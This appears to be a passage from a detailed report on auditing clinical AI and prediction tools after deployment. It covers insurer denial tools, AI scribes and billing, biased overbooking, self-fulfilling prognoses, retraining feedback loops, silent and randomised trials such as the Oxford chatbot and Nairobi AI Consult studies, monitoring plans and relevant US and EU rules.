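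If STAT's report is right, the accuracy of nH Predict hardly matters. Suppose the tool estimates 17 days for a group of patients who do need 17 days on average, but individually need anything from 10 to 30. Staff who have to keep each stay close to 17 days will send the patients who need longer home too early. The records will then show stays of about 17 days, making the tool look more accurate than it is. An auditor should therefore ask for the performance targets of the people who use a tool.

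### AI notes and bigger bills

Although insurers gain from denials, fuller notes bring doctors and hospitals more money. A doctor can charge more for a complex visit, so an AI scribe that writes down everything the patient mentions can raise the bill. It can also record more diagnoses, which can increase Medicare's payments to private plans.

In an invented example, a doctor sees 3,000 patients a year, and a scribe's fuller notes let the practice bill one visit in ten at a level that pays $40 more. That brings in $12,000 a year. If the scribe costs $3,000, the practice has a good reason to renew the contract even if the doctor saves no time.

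The evidence so far suggests that billing rises, though probably not by much. A 2025 policy brief by Tinglong Dai and colleagues described early reports from health systems, including one in Virginia where billed work rose by 11 percent and the number of serious diagnoses recorded per visit rose by 14 percent. Such reports often come from a vendor or its customers, who are more likely to publish good results, and they usually lack a comparison group. At the University of California, San Francisco, a 2026 study led by Jay Holmgren compared doctors who adopted scribes with colleagues who did not. It found a modest increase in billed work, partly because the adopters saw slightly more patients, and no increase in the share of claims that insurers refused.

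Bills can rise without anyone cheating. Busy doctors often leave problems they dealt with out of the record, so a scribe may be correcting that, and a more complete list of diagnoses can help the next doctor. But a scribe can also record a condition that the patient mentioned in passing and nobody treated. A lack of refused claims doesn't show that the diagnoses were justified, since an insurer usually sees the codes and not the conversation.

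A hospital could find out by having a coder compare a sample of notes with the audio of the visits. The coder shouldn't know which notes came from a scribe, and should also check whether each added diagnosis led to a test, a prescription or some advice. The hospital should also check whether the vendor's fee depends on revenue per visit.

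## Checking what happens once decisions follow the predictions

An audit of past records assumes that patients' outcomes would have been the same whatever their scores. This is true as long as nobody sees the scores. Once staff act on them, the scores affect who gets treated, who waits and what goes into next year's records. Some harms arise only then, even if the label is sound and no payment rewards errors.

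To check what happens once staff act on a tool's predictions, an auditor has to follow each prediction to the resulting decision, then to what happens to the patient, and finally to the data that will be used to train the next version of the tool.

### Missed appointments and double-booked slots

Scheduling tools that double-book slots use a method called predictive overbooking. A model estimates each patient's chance of turning up. A second program then arranges the day to minimise the "schedule cost", a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime.

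In an example from Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, a clinic fits five patients into four half-hour slots. With invented chances of turning up, the day looks like this:

| Slot | Patient | Chance of turning up | Average wait for those who come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | 90% | None |
| 9:30 | D and E | 50% each | 7.5 minutes each |
| 10:00 | C | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
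| 10:30 | B | 90% | 3.75 minutes |

This schedule is good by its own measure. The chance that both patients turn up is only 25 percent for D and E but 81 percent for A and B, so double-booking A and B would cause much more waiting. But the waiting falls mostly on C, D and E, and better predictions would only make the program more consistent in double-booking people like them.

Some of these patients miss appointments because they can't get there. In a press release quoted by Healthcare IT News, Shannon Harris, who worked on the research, said the systems penalise Black patients for socioeconomic problems "out of their control", such as lack of transport. Transport is probably not the whole explanation, since the children's no-show model described in *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* also predicted missed telehealth appointments well. The model's developers, too, want to use double booking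 to "minimize costs to the clinic".

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. They found that standard predictive overbooking would make the Black patients in the data wait about 30 percent longer. INFORMS applied this figure to doctors' offices in general in a press release, *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), but the figure comes from running scheduling methods on one clinic's records and on simulated patients.

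The researchers then tried four changes:

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | None |
| Same chance of turning up for everyone | None | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic details | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

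Leaving out postcode, marital status and employment did not remove the gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments carries much of the same information. The most successful change kept the predictions and altered only what the scheduling program minimised. Shanklin and colleagues write that the version without race "largely avoids" the trade-off between fairness and efficiency, but according to the original paper, such methods fail to achieve both. The figures support the original paper, since the version without race does hardly better than the one without the socio-economic details.

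Equal averages can still hide long waits. A White patient without a car may end up in a double-booked slot as often as before.

The schedule can also affect later data. A patient who waits an hour may skip the next visit, which lowers their predicted chance of attending and leads to another double-booked slot. Shanklin and colleagues warn of this loop but do not measure it. Comparing predictions with attendance would not reveal the loop, because the patient did miss the visit.

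Mount Sinai, a New York health system, runs Epic's no-show model when staff book an appointment and again every night in the week before it. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a system that records these predictions and compares them with actual attendance in each subgroup. To find the harm that Samorani and colleagues describe, a clinic would also have to log which slot each patient got and how many minutes they waited. The clinic could use the same prediction to offer patients a lift or a video call instead of a shared slot. If that worked, more of the patients predicted to miss their appointments would attend, and the model would look less accurate.

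### A model that harms patients and still looks accurate

When a model guides treatment decisions, its measured accuracy can improve because it is harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because of the side effects, the centre decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

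Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, and assuming that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, the result is:

| Policy | Alive at six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumours | Alive at six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
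| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

AUC measures discrimination as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5. Twenty more people die under the new policy, but the AUC rises because they belong to the group the model had already ranked lower.

The proof assumes that doctors treated either everyone or no one before they had the model. The model then splits patients into two groups and changes the treatment of only one, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment doesn't harm either group, and doctors reserve it for patients with the better outlook, the AUC cannot fall. If the treatment was helping the group that loses it, using the model harms that group. The model's initial accuracy makes no difference. In simulations with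 ordinary treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

Under the same conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
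| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

They offer this as a way to evaluate a model that a hospital has already started using without a proper trial, and don't recommend it as the normal way to evaluate new ones. Few hospitals treated all patients alike before introducing a model, and other things usually change at the same time.

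Calibration is a better check in this example. The model still forecasts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 percent now survive. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed any outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as before, or the treatment made no difference to those whose care changed. Steady calibration is therefore not evidence that a tool is helping. If the centre responds to the failed check by lowering the forecast to 20 percent, the model will be well calibrated again, but patients with fast-growing tumours will still go without treatment.

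The radiotherapy example assumes that doctors choose patients by their outlook and not by how much they would benefit. An oncologist might object that nobody would withhold radiotherapy from the patients who respond best to it, but doctors already use some scores to select patients by outlook. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile. That is humane if the treatment really is futile, but predictions from a model trained only to predict survival cannot establish this.

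### When a good alert looks like a bad one

The reverse happens when staff act on a warning and prevent the outcome. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and a hospital may switch off a tool that was saving lives.

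Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model. They altered the records as if staff had treated more of the patients the model flagged and some of those treatments had worked. Measured accuracy fell sharply, although the model's predictions had not changed. In a further simulation, a 16-percentage-point increase in the share of patients treated made the share of correct alerts look about 65 percent lower than it really was.

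They also propose a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (effect of the tool ÷ share of patients flagged)

The effect of the tool is the change it causes in the overall rate of the bad outcome, so it is negative if the tool helps. In an invented ward of 1,000 patients, the model flags 100, a share of 0.10. Without help, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, but staff treat them and prevent 30 cases. The observed share of flagged patients who deteriorate is therefore 0.20, and the effect across the ward is −0.03. The formula gives 0.20 − (−0.03 / 0.10) = 0.50, the share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated without help.

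The −0.03 is hard to estimate because the hospital has to know how well the treatment works in the patients who get it. This usually means adjusting for every important difference between treated and untreated patients. An overly optimistic estimate would make a poor model look good.

The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in an outside study than in the company's own figures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such a drop in performance can be partly a sign of success. Before accepting that explanation, an auditor should find out whether staff were acting on the alerts at the time.

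### Retraining on data the tool has shaped

Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on newer records. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warned that this could reinforce a self-fulfilling prediction. If a model gives some cancer patients a poor prognosis and doctors therefore offer them only palliative care, the deaths that follow appear in the newer records as evidence for the prognosis.

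Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of what retraining does in such cases. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. Each round of retraining then follows this rule:

next θ = the settings with the smallest average error on D(current θ)

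A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller prediction error on the data that its own use would produce. The two can differ, as in the paper's example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. The optimal model makes the coin more lopsided than the stable one does, because a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Both definitions concern prediction error, so a model that meets either one can still be bad for patients.

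An invented example shows how a group denied care comes to look cheaper. A care programme has 1,000 places for 1,000 town patients and 1,000 equally ill country patients. At first, each group has 500 places. Country patients have $500 less in recorded costs because they live far from a clinic. A place adds $4,000 to a patient's recorded costs through visits, tests and referrals.

The health system then starts to allocate places with a model that predicts each group's cost from the latest year's records. For every $100 by which country patients look cheaper, ten of their places go to town patients. The health system retrains the model every year:

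| Round | Average cost in the records, town | Average cost in the records, country | Gap | Places for country patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $10,500 | $500 | 450 |
| 2 | $11,200 | $10,300 | $900 | 410 |
| 3 | $11,360 | $10,140 | $1,220 | 378 |
| 4 | $11,488 | $10,012 | $1,476 | 352 |
| Eventually | $12,000 | $9,500 | $2,500 | 250 |

Nobody's health changes in this table. Country patients' costs fall because they get less care, and those lower costs lead the model to allocate them even less. They end up with 250 places, half as many as they had at the start. By then the model predicts both groups' costs exactly, and retraining it changes nothing.

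*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated to the outcomes it influences, even within many subgroups, and still predict those outcomes with the largest possible error.

A strict cut-off can make a model's predictions self-fulfilling after one round of retraining. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model used to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant gets a prediction of 9 percent, goes without ECMO and dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, the prediction for similar patients drops to zero. If ECMO later improves enough to save a third of these patients, the hospital's records won't show the improvement,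 because none of them receive ECMO.

As a remedy, Balcarcel and colleagues favour predicting a patient's outcome with a given treatment, such as survival with ECMO and survival without it, so that doctors could compare the two. But such a model needs data on similar patients who did get the treatment, ideally from a randomised trial, and the cut-off stops those data from accumulating.

### Weak loops and loops that correct errors

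The outcome of the care programme example depends heavily on one number. In each round, 80 percent of the current gap feeds into the next one, on top of the original $500. The final gap is therefore:

$500 / (1 − 0.8) = $2,500

If a place added only $1,000 to recorded costs, the fraction would be 0.2 and country patients would end up with about 438 places, slightly fewer than the 450 they would have if the health system used the model once and never retrained it. If a place added $5,000 or more, they would end up with none. The fraction is also smaller if staff often overrule the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain technical conditions, retraining settles at a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

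Feedback can also reduce an error. If nurses prevent so many hospital stays that each place lowers recorded costs by $1,000, town patients look cheaper as they gain places. Country patients would then settle at about 458 places, slightly more than without retraining. Care management is supposed to lower costs in this way, so nobody can tell whether feedback will increase or reduce the error without measuring how a place changes a patient's bills.

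The drawback of this kind of correction is that if a nurse kept Ruth out of hospital for a year, the next model might score her too low to keep the nurse. She might then get worse, qualify again the following year, and go on alternating. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which retraining alternates like this forever.

More recent theory is somewhat reassuring. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that a small share of data that doesn't depend on the model can be enough to steer retraining, even when the feedback is strong. This requires developers to normalise or regularise the model suitably, which means keeping its settings from growing too large. In a hospital, yearly blood tests from a random sample of patients might provide such data, but the paper applies its results to language models, not medical records.

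### What hospital studies have measured

Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions from two health systems to simulate what happens when staff act on a model's warnings. According to HealthDay (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after retraining, so it raised more false alarms.

One tool can also spoil the data for another. As Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains, a sepsis alert that works will prevent some deaths, so the records used to train a later model to predict death will include some very sick patients who survived for no visible reason. There is some evidence that alerts prevent deaths. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cites a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals that used an alert called TREWS.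 Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers did not assign quick responses at random, so some of the difference may come from the patients or the wards.

Studies published in 2026 of models used in hospitals have measured parts of the chain, but not a full cycle of retraining. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed the launch of a model that predicts deaths after surgery. The model's AUC fell modestly, and clinicians had acted on its output in some cases. But the original model had been trained on a different mix of patients, so the study can't show whether the fall came from successful treatment, the change in patients or both.

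*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested whether a model was only detecting what doctors had already decided. The researchers dropped all predictions made after a doctor had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. The AUC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis but not under the other two. This suggests the model did not depend much on those orders, though it doesn't show how the alerts affected patients.

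Accuracy can also fall because a hospital's patients or equipment have changed, in which case retraining may be the right response. Healthcare in Europe's *Strategies to prevent AI model data shifts in hospitals* reports on a York University study of a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto-area hospitals. In that study, continual retraining was one of the strategies that helped limit the damage from such shifts.

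A hospital therefore needs to know why its model's accuracy fell before it retrains the model. The work of Ansari and colleagues suggests a simple first check. If the tool influences care only through its alerts, outcomes should change among the patients it flags and stay the same among those it doesn't. If outcomes also change among patients without alerts, something else has changed, such as the mix of patients. Nurses may also be spending so much time on flagged patients that the others get less care, so the hospital should look at staffing too.

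## Measuring what happens to patients after deployment, and who must do it

A hospital can explain a change in a model's accuracy much more easily if it measured patients' outcomes before staff saw any scores. Evaluation in live care therefore usually starts with silent running, in which the model produces scores but staff don't see them. Staff then start using the tool, ideally in random order, and the hospital tracks patients for as long as it uses the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends two rounds of tests on past data, followed by much the same sequence, for software that helps choose heart drugs.

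| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Whether the tool works on today's patients, and how many alerts staff would get | What staff would do with the alerts |
| Staged introduction | How staff use the tool, and any large harm | A small effect, if other things changed at the same time |
| Randomised introduction | The average effect on the outcomes measured | Rare harms, late effects and outcomes nobody recorded |
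| Long-term monitoring | Rare harms and changes over time | Whether the tool caused them, unless there is a comparison group |

### Silent running

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes silent running at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of babies' swollen kidneys and predicts which babies have a blockage that needs surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. In the silent trial its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

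The new patients were younger, and a different share of the blocked kidneys were on the right, so the team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. This raised the AUC to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a fault that no test on the original data could have found. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

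But the label was whether the child eventually had surgery, which depends on surgeons' decisions as well as on the kidney. If surgeons operate too readily on some children, a model that copies them will still do well in a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the tool's output against the patients' actual clinical condition. There are no formal guidelines yet, though Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project to write some.

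A hospital can learn more from this stage by recording the outcomes it plans to track later, such as waiting times and deaths, separately for each group of patients. It also needs to decide beforehand what researchers should do if the silent tool flags a patient in danger whom staff have missed.

### Introducing a tool in random order

A hospital that wants to give a deterioration alert to six wards can add one ward a month, in random order, and each month compare the wards that have the alert with those still waiting for it. If the most enthusiastic ward went first instead and its patients did better, the staff's enthusiasm might be the reason. Six wards are too few to detect a small effect, but adding them in random order costs almost nothing extra.

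Randomising individual patients often doesn't work, because a doctor who learns something from the tool will use it with the next patient too. Researchers therefore randomise doctors or wards. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information, and the trial has to be larger by this factor:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how alike the results of the same doctor's patients are. With 90 patients per doctor, a ρ of just 0.0056 means the trial needs 50 percent more patients.

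*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 8,532 AI-related trials on the US government's register, but almost none tested generative or semi-autonomous systems. Two of the few large trials of generative AI show why a good intermediate score isn't enough to predict what happens to people.

### The Oxford chatbot trial

In a 2026 KFF poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32 percent of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot serves that purpose only if the person makes a better decision, but developers mostly test whether its answers are right.

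Bean, Payne and colleagues measured both in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

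Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

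The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations. They often missed it because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The models also mentioned many wrong conditions, and people could hardly tell which were right. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

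Tests without human participants would have missed the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them.

The participants were not ill, and a person with a real headache may describe it better than someone working from a script, or may panic and describe it worse. The trial also measured participants' decisions, not their health. The models it tested are now old. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers reply that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a later study that found significant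 limitations in how ChatGPT Health judged the urgency of acute problems. But that study used 60 written cases and no human users, so it can't show whether newer chatbots are better at drawing out a missing symptom. Someone would have to repeat the Oxford trial with current models to find out.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool, built on GPT-4o, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore it.

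*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

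Penda also ran the tool silently for the comparison group, so it could count how often each group ended a visit with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were mostly not acting on it. Penda coached them, praised those who used the tool well, and told each how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

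By then the rate of unresolved alerts had become a target, and it depends on what clinicians type. A clinician can clear an alert by examining the patient again or by adding a line to the notes. The panel of doctors who rated the visits also saw only the notes, so better note-writing could explain part of the fall in errors. The alerts do reflect something doctors care about, since the panel found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis and in 21 percent of those that ended with a green one, although the panel and the tool were reading the same notes.

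The patients' own reports were less encouraging. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients gave no answer.

A separate randomised trial began in April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the results for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The staff who phoned patients and the doctors who judged the outcomes didn't know who had used the tool.

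| Outcome | Odds ratio, with the tool against without (95% confidence interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Uncertain |
| Death or hospital stay | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) | Very uncertain |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) | Better |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | Better |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) | Uncertain |
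| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) | No sign of a difference |

Before adjustment, treatment failed more often with the tool (2.2 percent) than without it (2.0 percent), but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower with the tool. The trial randomised clinicians, and the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the control group's. The adjusted figure allows for differences between clinics, so it is probably the better guide. It is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

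The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 percent. The best estimate of the benefit was about half that, or five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent with the same allowance for clustering, the trial would have needed about 16,000 patients in each group, more than three times as many as it had. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

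The tool improved the notes, but nobody yet knows whether it improved patients' health. The trial may understate what the tool can do. Unlike the first study, it offered clinicians no incentives to follow the tool's advice, and Penda's care was already better than that of many clinics. Many of the patients had infections, which often clear up within two weeks whatever the clinician does. In a later analysis, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the language model cost 4 cents. A clinic whose stated goal was better records or cheaper prescribing could reasonably keep using the tool.

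Future trials could avoid relying on notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool in two Nigerian clinics. A doctor on site also examined each patient, and common conditions were checked with laboratory tests, whose results don't depend on how well a note is written.

### Epic's sepsis model since 2021

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, but its best-known outside test came only in 2021, from Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations and produced the AUC of 0.63 mentioned earlier. Wong's team also checked what the alerts added to existing care. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. This figure is closer to the stated goal than the AUC, because an alert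 can do little for a patient whom doctors are already treating. But the study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Bellibatlu and colleagues note that Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023. The company now advises hospitals to train it on their own records before use. Local training can help a lot. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite a model that predicts heavy bleeding after childbirth. It had an AUC of 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, and refitting it to the local data raised the AUC to 0.75.

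The 2021 figures describe a version that Epic has replaced, so a hospital can't use them to judge how well the current one works. The hospital would have to run the current version on its own patients without showing staff the alerts, and count how many patients the tool flags before treatment starts. It would then have to show staff the alerts and measure deaths and antibiotic use. Antibiotic use is a balancing measure, an outcome that a hospital tracks to see whether an improvement elsewhere causes harm. A sepsis alert could lead doctors to give antibiotics to many people who don't need them.

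### A monitoring plan for a tool that refuses care

Monitoring is hardest when a tool limits care, because refused patients tend to drop out of the records. Suppose Ruth, the invented patient with heart failure, has an insurer that uses a tool to review requests for nursing care after a hospital stay. The insurer should follow everyone who made a request, including people who gave up or died before a decision. Its claims data already show emergency admissions for both refused and approved patients, but it would have to phone people to learn whether they can manage at home.

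A plan could look like this, with thresholds that the insurer sets before the tool goes live:

| Measure | Patients followed | Source | Example of a threshold for investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission within 90 days | All approved and refused | Claims | Two points above the rate during silent running |
| Death within 90 days | All approved and refused | Membership and death records | Any death within 14 days of a refusal |
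| Ability to wash, eat and take medicines | Random sample of both groups | Phone call after 30 days | One in ten refused patients can't manage |
| Unpaid care by relatives | The same sample | The same call | A relative has had to stop work |
| Wrong refusals | Random sample of refusals that nobody appealed | Outside clinicians who don't see the tool's advice | More than 5 percent |
| Waiting | Everyone | Time from first request to start of care | More than three days on average |

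The insurer should report each measure separately for groups the tool might treat differently, such as rural patients or those without family nearby.

Refusals may be harming patients even if refused patients end up in hospital as emergencies less often than approved patients, say 10 percent against 14 percent. Refused patients are probably healthier to begin with, and without the refusal their emergency admission rate might have been 7 percent.

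The insurer could get a fair comparison by approving a random half of the requests that the tool would narrowly refuse. Nobody would get less care than the tool would have given them. Suppose emergency admissions are 10 percent among those approved this way and 12 percent among those refused. The number of patients needed in each arm, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, is:

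n ≈ 7.85 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

With 2,000 borderline requests a year, this would take almost four years. To test whether refusals harm a group that makes up 15 percent of patients, the trial would need about 25,600 patients per arm to include enough members of that group, which would take more than 25 years. Several insurers could pool their data, or the trial could recruit mainly from that group.

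In a small study with 500 patients per arm and the same two-point difference, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 6 points. An insurer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even if its tool was sending one extra refused patient in 50 to hospital. The plan should require the insurer to report the whole interval and should state how large an increase in hospital admissions the insurer is prepared to accept.

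Appeals are a convenient measure because insurers already count them, but as in the nH Predict lawsuit, they show little about the refusals that nobody challenged. If an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 75 win, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.75 to 99.75 percent, even if every appeal decision was right. A fall in successful appeals is also hard to interpret, since the tool may have improved or patients may have stopped appealing.

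A random sample is more useful. Suppose outside clinicians review 300 of the refusals that nobody appealed and find 45 were wrong. That is 15 percent, with a confidence interval of about 11 to 19 percent, so the insurer probably refused between 1,100 and 1,900 people who should have had care. It should then offer care to the wrongly refused patients in the sample and look for others like them.

A rule for stopping an AI tool has to specify which person or committee can switch it off and how requests will be handled afterwards. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board first reviewed the data after 1,000 patients and could recommend a suspension. The investigators had to report every death to the board within 48 hours.

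Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a committee runs an ordinary 5 percent significance test ten times as data build up, it has about a 19 percent chance of seeing a "significant" difference when none exists. Drug trials often require very strong evidence for stopping early, to limit this risk. A looser rule makes more sense for a tool used to refuse care, because a mistaken pause costs the insurer some money, but patients' health could suffer if the committee wrongly delays one. The committee could pause automatic referrals for refusal at the first warning sign and require stronger evidence before it withdraws the tool permanently.

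### What the law requires

Few organisations measure what happens to patients after they deploy an AI tool. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that laws rarely require it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

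The main rules in the United States and the European Union are below. Several were under revision in 2026, so anyone who relies on one should check for later amendments.

| Rule | Main duty | Dates | Must anyone compare the target with the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rule for records software (HTI-1) | Show users a tool's purpose, output and test results | Applied from January 2025; the health department proposed removing these duties in December 2025 | No |
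| US health discrimination rule (Section 1557) | Look for tools that use race, sex, age or similar inputs, and reduce the risk of discrimination | Applied from May 2025 | No |
| US prior authorization rule (CMS) | Publish rates of approval, denial and approval after appeal | First figures due in March 2026 | No |
| California's SB 1120 | Leave medical denials to licensed clinicians and review the tool's outcomes periodically | Applied from January 2025 | Not explicitly |
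| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | State what the data are supposed to measure, examine them for bias and monitor the tool | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Partly |

The HTI-1 rule covers predictive tools that makers of certified records software supply to their customers. It helps auditors because it puts a tool's intended use and its output in the same list. The list could show, for example, that a score is meant to find patients who need help and that it predicts cost. But the hospital must notice the difference itself, and the list may disappear if the health department adopts its proposal.

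Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by most organisations that receive federal health money, and its 2024 rule applies this ban to decision-support tools. Under the rule, these organisations must try to identify tools that use race or other protected traits as inputs. The cost-based score in the 2019 study didn't use race, so a hospital that checked only for race as an input would have missed it. The general ban still applies to such a tool, but someone has to detect the discrimination first.

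Rules on coverage decisions mostly cover who makes them. Private Medicare plans have to consider each patient's circumstances and can't refuse care on an algorithm's output alone. California requires a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity, and Texas has barred software from making such denials since September 2025. These laws may stop the crudest uses of a tool, but a clinician with a target to meet can still sign a bad denial. Maryland also requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes at least every quarter. None of these state laws defines "outcomes" as patients' health, so an insurer might count only how often reviewers agreed with the software. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to private Medicare plans or employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

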